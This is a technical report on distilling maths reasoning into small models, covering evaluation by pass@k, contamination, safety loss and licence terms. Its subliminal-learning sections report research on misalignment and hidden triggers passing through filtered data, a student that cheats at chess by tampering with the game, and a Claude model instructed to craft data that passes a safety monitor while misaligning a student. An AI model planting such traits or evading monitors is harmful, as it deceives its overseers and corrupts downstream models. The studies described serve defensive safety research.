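$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

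The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* attempts that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 64, pass@1 is 3.1% and pass@8 is 23.6%. Drawing more than *k* attempts gives a steadier estimate than drawing exactly *k* and noting whether any succeeded.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third problem 0.3% of the time, while another solves all three 50% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, at 60% against 50%. With 256 attempts per problem, the second will almost certainly solve all three, while the first has a pass@256 of about 85%.

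In this literature, an "unsolvable" problem is only one that a model failed on every attempt. The model's true success rate may still be above zero. After 256 failures, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

### Whether distillation widens the range of solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

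| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but it could solve fewer problems overall. The same pattern appeared with other models and benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

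By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k of DeepSeek's 7B student stayed well above its base model's at every number of attempts they tried. They concluded that distillation had given the student ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

Kim and colleagues asked what the student had to learn from its teacher for this to happen. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained one, and they trained the other themselves on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, using only problems that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. This second student could learn the teacher's way of reasoning but, they argued, no new mathematical knowledge.

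DeepSeek's student reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 56.7% for the base model, and doubling the base model's attempts didn't narrow the gap. The second student's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Of 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the second student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

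Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation lets a student solve new kinds of problems only when it adds knowledge. Their experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of knowledge, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and far more examples, probably including much harder problems, and any of these could have helped. The difference on AIME was also only four questions. The result suggests including problems that the student currently never solves, since practice on problems it sometimes solves mostly improves reliability.

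The finding about reinforcement learning is more disputed than the finding about distillation. One objection, from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is that when answers are numerical, a large *k* increasingly rewards lucky guesses. The paper proposes counting only the problems on which at least a chosen share of attempts succeed, which changes the ranking of training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a related measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

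Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. They could assess six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and five had at least one correct line of reasoning. This is some evidence against pure luck, but six problems are too few to rule it out.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports Yue and colleagues. Across six comparisons, models kept 93% to 99% of the problems their base models could solve but gained fewer new ones than they lost. It also reports that a base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME with 8,192 attempts per problem, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 83.3%. The AIME figures are weak evidence, because random guessing would almost certainly find each answer within 8,192 attempts.

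Work from 2026 suggests both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had never solved became solvable, but more became unsolvable as training continued, so the gains did not show in the total. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how new problems become solvable. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds on about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds on about 36%. Practice on easier problems can therefore make harder ones solvable without teaching any new technique.

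Guidance from a teacher can also improve the results of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

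Distillation doesn't always widen the range, however. On-policy distillation may even have narrowed it for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

### Ability the student already had

Some of the apparent gain comes from teaching a base model to answer in the expected form. Alibaba's own instruct models help to estimate how much, because they start from the same base models but didn't train on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These are Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores:

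| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | 51.7 | 5.7 |
| Alibaba's instruct version | 74.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek's student | 84.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 64.3 | 8.7 |
| Alibaba's instruct version | 82.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek's student | 94.1 | 39.0 |

At 1.5B parameters, the instruct version scores 23 points higher than the base model on MATH-500, and DeepSeek's student scores 33 points higher. On the harder AIME, the gains over the base model are 6 and about 17 points. Comparing the student only with the base model therefore exaggerates the teacher's contribution, especially on easier tests. Part of the student's lead over the instruct version may come from output length, since the original Qwen models could write at most 4,096 tokens.

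Another useful control is to train the student on its own correct solutions. When Kim and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its accuracy on the 7,500 training problems rose by 10.7 points, but its score on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training the same model on solutions from a version trained with reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score to 74.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the better-written solutions. The first result also shows why accuracy on training problems does not measure ability.

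Reinforcement learning results are similarly hard to interpret, because recent base models may have been pretrained on reasoning traces. To rule this out, DeepSeek's researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary instruct version scored 7.9%. A 7B model can therefore improve a good deal without a teacher or earlier exposure to one. The trained model still scored far below DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, but that student started from a newer model.

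### Contests held after training

Since decontamination can't undo exposure during pretraining, the best check for memorised test problems is a contest held after the student's release.

DeepSeek released its student models on January 20, 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME. The table shows each student's gain over its starting model on the 2024 and 2025 exams, calculated from Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores.

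| Model | Training method | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Distillation | +17.4 | +16.6 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | Distillation | +31.6 | +30.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Distillation | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Distillation | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
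| LIMR-7B | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The distilled students kept their gains over their base models on the 2025 exam. If they had simply memorised the 2024 problems, most of the gain should have disappeared. The comparison uses gains rather than raw scores because the 2025 exam appears to have been harder. The score of DeepSeek's 7B student fell from 52.3% to 39.0%, and its base model's score fell as well.

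Two of the models trained by reinforcement learning lost their entire gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to older contests. DeepScaleR kept its gain, so the problem doesn't affect every model trained this way.

The teacher's results are also reassuring, because DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly as well on the 2025 AIME (75%) as on the 2024 one (79.8%). A new exam isn't a perfect safeguard, because contest writers reuse ideas and similar problems may already be online. It also becomes less reliable over time, since a model released months later may have trained on it, or its developers may have chosen their data with it in mind.

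### Unfamiliar problems and proofs

Gains shrink on problems that look less like the training set. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that OpenThinker-7B beat its starting model by 18 points on the 2024 AIME but by only 3 on Minerva, a set of university-level questions in mathematics and science. Its successor, OpenThinker2, did far better on the AIME but scored 33.9% on Minerva, a point below the model both had started from. OpenThinker2 also scored 7 points lower than the first OpenThinker on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on OlympiadBench, so choosing between them by AIME scores alone would have meant choosing the wrong model for general use.

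The traces also affect how much students improve outside mathematics. Luo and colleagues trained their students only on mathematics, then tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Students trained on traces without failed steps generally did better in both mathematics and science.

A student may also be weak in the same subjects as its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, and did better in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics. Rejection sampling widens the imbalance because it keeps fewer solutions in subjects where the teacher often fails. An overall score can hide these differences, so developers should report results by subject.

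A model's ability to get right answers is a poor guide to how well it writes proofs. DeepSeek-R1's results on two American contests would have qualified it for the USAMO, the national olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human judges grade several reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO shortly after it took place. DeepSeek-R1 earned less than 5% of the available points.

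That result comes from models of early 2025 that were trained mainly to reach correct final answers. Developers have since trained models specifically to write and check proofs, as NVIDIA did with its collection of formal problems. But a student that learned from traces checked by their final answers has had no such training, so its AIME score gives little reason to trust its proofs. Anyone who needs proofs should either test the student in a formal language such as Lean or have people grade a sample of its proofs.

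### Where small students store a teacher's style

A November 2026 study looked for the effects of distillation inside the student. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, used teachers that blended the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{short}}$$

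Here θ is a model's parameters and λ is the share taken from the short-answer model. At some point as λ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher stops writing long, reflective traces. The researchers trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from three such families of teachers. They used LoRA at rank 16, so each trained addition can change a layer's output along 16 directions.

Students of teachers that still wrote long traces shared between five and eight of these directions. Removing the shared directions from the students cut their use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of its former level. It also made them more accurate:

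| Student (average of nine combinations) | Tokens per answer | Score on 200 MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long traces | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same, with shared directions removed | 1,075 | 24.7% |

The long-trace style hurt these students. When the researchers added the shared directions at double strength to students that had learned short answers, the reflective words returned, but most answers never finished.

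The experiment located a writing habit. It can't show where a successful student stores mathematical ability, because these students had gained none, which makes them an extreme case of the learnability gap. The shared directions may not be special, because in several combinations, removing other large parts of the update reduced the reflective words almost as much. Larger students that do improve, and students trained without LoRA, may store what they learn differently.

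### Checklist for judging a claimed gain

- **Starting point:** The developer tested the student before and after training with the same problems and software, and with a suitable prompt format and enough tokens for each version.
- **Controls:** The comparison includes an ordinary instruct version of the same base model and, if possible, a copy trained on its own correct answers.
- **Chance:** Scores on AIME-sized tests are averages of at least ten runs, with the spread reported, and a test with several hundred problems shows the same improvement.
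- **New problems:** The gain persists on a contest held after the release of the base model, the teacher and the training set.
- **Range:** Pass@k results state *k*, use the same *k* for both models and allow for lucky guesses.
- **Reasoning:** Someone has read a sample of correct solutions and counted the answers that ran out of tokens.
- **Intended use:** The tests include the subjects and types of answer that users will need, with separate grading for proofs.

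## What a student picks up besides mathematics

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for everything it does, so training on mathematics can also change how a student behaves on other tasks. Some of these changes come from the teacher, and they can occur even after filtering removes every visible sign of them from the training data. Others come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the source of the solutions.

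### Traits hidden in filtered solutions

Cloud, Le and colleagues described changes of the first kind in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. This student model also came to prefer owls.

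They then repeated the experiment with mathematics and a more worrying trait, misalignment. The teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, wrote step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. A student trained on the filtered solutions still became misaligned. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design that all these experiments share. A filter removes explicit and subtle references to the trait, and a control student trains on the same kind of data from an unmodified model. The control separates the teacher's influence from the effect of fine-tuning on that kind of text.

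A correct solution can carry a trait because the problem determines the answer but not the wording. In the solution about Natalia's clips, "May" and "she" were both good continuations of "Half of 48 is 24, so". A change in the teacher's traits may slightly shift the odds between them. One such choice reveals nothing about the teacher, but a training set contains many thousands. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews one explanation, that the signal comes from rare positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens. Checking answers and searching for suspicious words do not detect this signal.

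Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment a teacher can pass to a student through mathematics. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful responses about medicine or sport, and used each as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same model. On average, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The table gives the students' rates after training on either MATH problems or general prompts.

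| What the teacher supplied | General prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Token probabilities on its own responses | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Token scores on the student's attempts | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Training on mathematics transferred much less harmful behavior than training on general text, even though the MATH runs used six times as many examples. It still made harmful answers about four times as common as in the original model. On-policy distillation did not prevent this, although the student never trained on text the teacher had written. Training on the teacher's probabilities for MATH's own reference solutions also raised the rate of harmful answers to 21.8%.

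The 6.7% is the rate of an untrained model, so fine-tuning alone could explain part of the rise. But when Askin and colleagues gave already misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students recovered with every source of training text, including mathematics, which counts against that explanation.

A milder trait was harder to detect. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained students on filtered GSM8K solutions from teachers with a favourite animal. The students rarely named the animal when asked plain questions, but did so more often when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. A student trained on mathematics may therefore pass an ordinary chat test and show the trait only in contexts like its training data.

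### Why the starting weights matter

In the original experiments, the owl preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026). Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

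A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the teacher is the shared starting model plus a small change in weights, δ. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change gives

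$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The training text affects the size of the step through *J* but can't reverse its direction. Since δ contains everything that sets the teacher apart, the student may pick up the teacher's preference for owls along with the numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the gap between them is no longer small and a given weight may have unrelated functions in each.

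The theorem covers a single training step and doesn't predict which traits will appear after thousands of them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, in a roughly constant direction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences gave the student a similar shift, and cancelling that shift removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. Such directions often don't carry over between models. Adding OLMo-3-7B's own direction for a trait to its activations made it worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait.

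A shared base isn't strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small models whose histories they could compare. All rows of the table except the last cover versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. The table shows the number of runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase in those runs.

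| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights before pretraining | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical effect was far smaller between different models, but there were exceptions, including a 61-point increase in one run between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. Using a teacher with a different base model therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

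### Replications and disputes

The effect varies widely between models and traits. In van der Weijden and colleagues' replication, a Qwen2.5-7B student named one politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. The control student named him in 0.06%. Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect across the tests, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. The researchers did not repeat the misalignment or mathematics experiments.

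Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank addition (LoRA). It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

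Later work confirms that low-rank training matters but disputes the word "artifact". Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, tuning the learning rate for each method. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 addition. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia. Full fine-tuning may protect a student that learns from a few thousand solutions, but it is a doubtful safeguard when there are hundreds of thousands.

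More complicated traits can also pass through unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another trial, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. Both students learned from the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text.

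*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that carry out tasks on a computer. Students picked up a teacher's preference for unsafe actions from examples that looked safe and contained no telltale keywords.

Someone could also design training data to get past a filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic researchers instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. Data that passes a monitor is therefore not necessarily safe, but because this data was deliberately deceptive, the result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary mathematical traces cause harm.

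### Whether students lose their refusals

AI companies that object to unauthorised distillation have warned that the resulting models lose safeguards. The warning is plausible, because a set of mathematical solutions contains no refusals for the student to learn from. Distillation also can't copy protections that run outside the model, such as a provider's monitoring of its customers.

The most direct test compares students with the models they started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) does this for DeepSeek's six students, using Chinese-language prompts. It measures how often each model refused and how often its replies were harmful, before distillation, after it, and after further safety training. Both rates matter because a model that refuses less often can still give fewer harmful replies if it answers sensitive questions carefully.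 The safety training made harmful replies less common in every student, but the largest reduction, in the Llama 70B student, was only 2.6%.

Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even without a teacher model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary low-rank training on GSM8K, which has human-written solutions, made both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though training on harmful data weakened their safety more. Some of the loss of safety that companies attribute to distillation would probably occur with any narrow fine-tuning.

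Students can also copy a teacher's poor habits in handling harmful requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that whether DeepSeek's Llama 8B student refused sometimes depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. The same openings had similar effects in DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student. A common base model can't explain the similarity, because the two students have different ones. They probably learned the habit from the text of the teacher's reasoning traces.

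Training on a teacher's safe answers doesn't always fix this. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still gave harmful responses after training on safe ones from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the teacher's reasoning traces didn't identify the request as harmful, and others included dangerous details before reaching an acceptable answer. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep both kinds of trace.

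Further safety training can often partly restore lost safeguards with little loss of reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) averages harmful-response rates on three tests with the rate of refusing harmless requests, so a lower average is better. The training cut the average for DeepSeek's 1.5B student from 50.2% to 42.2%, and the student's reasoning score rose from 53.8% to 57.3%. For the Llama 8B student, the average fell by more than half, to 19.1%, and the reasoning score stayed almost the same.

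Attempts to repair a student's safety behaviour also need testing. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distilling refusals made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Restricting the data to simple refusals reversed this effect for two of three models, but GSM8K scores still fell.

The companies' warning is therefore reasonable when nobody has tested the student, but the loss is not unique to distillation and can be repaired. None of these measurements covers a student of a current proprietary model. Askin and colleagues' results with aligned teachers suggest that distillation can sometimes pass on good behaviour too.

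### Precautions for developers

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. DeepSeek did this with its Qwen and Llama students, and a Qwen student of gpt-oss-120B would also qualify. Models from the same developer may share a base, so their documentation is worth checking. The precaution is harder to follow in on-policy distillation, where the teacher is often closely related to the student, as it was in Thinking Machines Lab's work. A developer who uses such a pair should test the teacher's general behaviour before training and the student's afterwards.

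*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has a useful protocol for measuring refusals. It fine-tunes students on 2,000 GSM8K examples, repeating the training with five random seeds, and tests them on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. A judge model from another family grades the replies, because searching for stock phrases misses some refusals. With 420 prompts and a refusal rate near 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points, so a drop of one or two points may be due to chance.

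*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that a test for the teacher's known trait can miss changes in other traits. Open questions about advice, preferences and politics cover more of the student's behaviour than tests of refusals alone. Because hidden traits can depend on context, the developer should ask these questions with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with the system prompt used in training. Comparing the student with a control student trained on another teacher's solutions to the same problems helps to show whether a change came from the teacher.

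Egan and colleagues propose looking for a trait nobody has identified by training copies of one model on several kinds of data from the same teacher, such as mathematics, code and summaries. Each task needs different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way each time. Their method estimates that common change and subtracts it from the student. It removed animal preferences with little effect on task scores, but they tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 training.

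Developers should record the exact version of the teacher, its base model and any system prompt it had while writing the solutions. If someone later discovers a fault in the teacher, they can use the record to identify which students need retesting. Without a record, an investigator may have to infer the teacher from the student's behaviour, for example from traits it appears to have inherited.

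## What open licences and proprietary terms allow

A group should check what it is allowed to do before it generates any solutions, because a problem found later may mean discarding them and retraining the student. The teacher, the problems, any ready-made dataset and the student's base model each need a separate check, because permission for one doesn't cover the others. Models that judge, filter or rewrite solutions need checking too. A group that selects questions with an OpenAI model, as the OpenThoughts project did, has to consider OpenAI's terms even if its teacher is open-weight.

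An open-weight model's licence sets conditions for using, changing and sharing its weights. A proprietary service's terms of use are a contract between the provider and the account holder. A group that rents an open-weight model through a hosting company must follow both the model's licence and the host's terms. Whether a court would enforce these documents is a separate question from what they permit.

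Terms change, so it is worth saving a dated copy of each document as a record of which version covered a given batch of solutions. Anthropic, for instance, can normally change its *Commercial Terms of Service* on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

### Open-weight licences, version by version

The Apache Software Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software projects, has drafted a review of AI licences and terms by exact model version, with entries dated August 2026. The review covers whether people who receive AI-written code take on any conditions, not whether a model's outputs may be used to train another model. It therefore lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's services in its most permissive group, although both companies restrict such training. The review is a good index of licences, but a listing in that group does not mean that distillation is permitted.

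The MIT License allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the licensed material, provided that every copy includes the copyright notice and licence text. It doesn't mention a model's outputs, but DeepSeek, which released R1 under this licence, stated in the release that users may distil the model to train other language models. The notice requirement applies to copies of R1's weights, not to a set of its solutions, which contains no weights.

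The Apache License 2.0 is similar but includes an express patent licence. Anyone who redistributes the licensed work must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files. This licence doesn't restrict outputs either. OpenAI released gpt-oss under it, so a group can train on solutions from OpenAI's open-weight models even where the company's terms forbid training on outputs from its services. The main teachers behind OpenMathReasoning, OpenThoughts3 and Nemotron-Math were all released under MIT or Apache licences.

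A family name is not enough to identify a licence. The Apache Software Foundation found these differences between closely related models:

- **DeepSeek-V3:** The original release has a custom licence whose use restrictions extend to outputs. V3-0324, a later version, has the MIT License.
- **Qwen2.5-Coder:** The 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B instruct models have the Apache licence. The 3B models are for non-commercial research or evaluation only.
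- **Qwen3.8:** The 27B model has the Apache licence. The 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship has a custom licence, under which large model-hosting and coding-assistant businesses need separate permission.

The general Qwen2.5 family has the same exception at 3B. Qwen2.5-3B is a common student in published experiments, so a company could follow a published recipe exactly and have no right to sell the resulting model.

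Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama or its outputs. A developer could train a Llama 3 student on Llama 3 solutions, but not a Qwen student. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, in July 2024, but required anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and makes it available to put "Llama" at the start of its name. A Qwen student trained on Llama 3.1 solutions would therefore need a name beginning with "Llama", although it contains none of Meta's weights.

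Llama 4 keeps this naming rule. The Apache Software Foundation's draft lists Llama 2, Code Llama and Llama 4 in one row, with restrictions on using their outputs to improve other models. That description fits the old ban better than the current naming rule, so anyone working with Llama should read the licence for the exact version.

Google doesn't claim ownership of Gemma's outputs, but its Gemma Terms of Use define a "model derivative" to include a model trained on synthetic data from Gemma so that it performs similarly. A student can therefore come under the terms even if it started from another company's weights. Its developer must then pass on Google's use restrictions, supply a copy of the terms and include a notice. Google released its newest family, Gemma 4, under the Apache licence instead, but the older terms still cover Gemma 1 to 3n and several specialised versions.

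| Licence | Examples | Training another model on outputs | Resulting duties for the student's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Phi-4 | Allowed | None |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 | Allowed | None |
| Early Llama licences | Llama 2, Llama 3 | Barred, except for the same Llama version and its derivatives | Not applicable to other students |
| Later Llama licences | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed | Start the student's name with "Llama" |
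| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 1 to 3n | Allowed, but the student may count as a derivative | Pass on the use restrictions, terms and notice |
| Qwen Research License | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Non-commercial use only | Display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" |

The table covers the use of these models as teachers. A developer who uses one as the student's base has further duties, because the finished student contains the licensed weights.

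### Who owns the outputs of a proprietary model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all leave ownership of ordinary text outputs with the customer. OpenAI assigns the customer any rights it has in them. Anthropic does the same, but only if the customer complies with its terms. According to the Apache Software Foundation, Google claims no ownership of the content its Gemini services generate, and users of xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's hosted service own their outputs.

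Clauses on output ownership divide rights between the provider and the customer, but the same contract can limit what the customer does with text it owns, including training on it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, assign outputs to the user and ban using them to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* do the same.

The ownership clauses also don't rule out other people's rights in the text. If a customer pastes a copyrighted contest problem into a prompt and the model repeats it in its solution, the provider cannot give the customer rights to that problem.

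### What training the providers bar

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses and developers bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models, but only models that compete with its products and services. This restriction was already in its terms of 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023). The agreement doesn't define "compete". OpenAI's services solve mathematics problems, so even a small student model that only does mathematics is hard to describe as non-competing if it is offered to the public.

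The agreement allows two exceptions. A customer may use outputs to develop a model that mainly classifies or organises data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute the model or sell access to it. A customer may also use outputs to fine-tune models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the agreement, had essentially the same exceptions.

For a mathematics project, the first exception could cover an in-house model that sorts problems by subject or marks solutions as right or wrong, but not a student model that writes solutions. The second exception would cover fine-tuning like that of Ho and colleagues, but it wouldn't give the group a small model to run on its own hardware.

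OpenAI's terms ban using outputs to "develop" competing models, which is broader than training on them. If a group uses scores from an OpenAI judge to choose which solutions enter the training set, those scores arguably help to develop the student, even though the student isn't trained on the judge's text. The group can avoid this question by using an open-weight judge.

OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid extracting outputs automatically or programmatically. A script that collects thousands of solutions through a ChatGPT subscription would break the terms even if the student model didn't compete with anything. Developers with a permitted use need the API, which is built for access by software.

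Anthropic's rules are stricter and spread over several documents. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also forbid supporting someone else's attempt. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is part of those terms, bars using outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes. The policy also applies to people who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

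Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is harder to reconcile with that policy. It first prohibits training any AI model without written permission, but then allows training models that don't compete with Anthropic's own, such as classifiers and tools for summarising or searching text. Its list of prohibited uses includes training models for open-ended text generation and using outputs as training targets.

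All of these documents prohibit supervised fine-tuning of a mathematics student model on Claude's solutions, because it uses them as training targets. It is less clear whether an in-house answer checker is allowed, since the help page seems to permit it but the policy seems to require authorisation. Getting written permission is the safe option, as the help page may carry less weight than the contract.

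Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar individual users from developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This wording could cover any model, or only models that form part of a competing product. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make one clear exception for business customers, who may train models through Anthropic's fine-tuning services if the training is solely for use of those services.

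Google has narrowed its ban on model development to competing models. In March 2023, it barred users of its generative AI services from developing "machine learning models or related technology" in general. In a version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* from April 2025, the ban covers only models that compete with services such as the Gemini API. Those terms also forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. The summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, from May 2026, still lists a ban on developing competing models.

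The Apache Software Foundation notes that Google bars training on Gemini results grounded in Google Search or Google Maps. A group that turns on web search to help the teacher with an obscure theorem could therefore face an additional restriction that doesn't apply to ordinary answers.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Only DeepSeek allowed users to train models on outputs. According to the Apache Software Foundation's draft, anyone who publishes DeepSeek's outputs must also verify them and mark them as AI-generated. These duties come from the terms of DeepSeek's hosted service and don't apply to a group that runs R1 itself.

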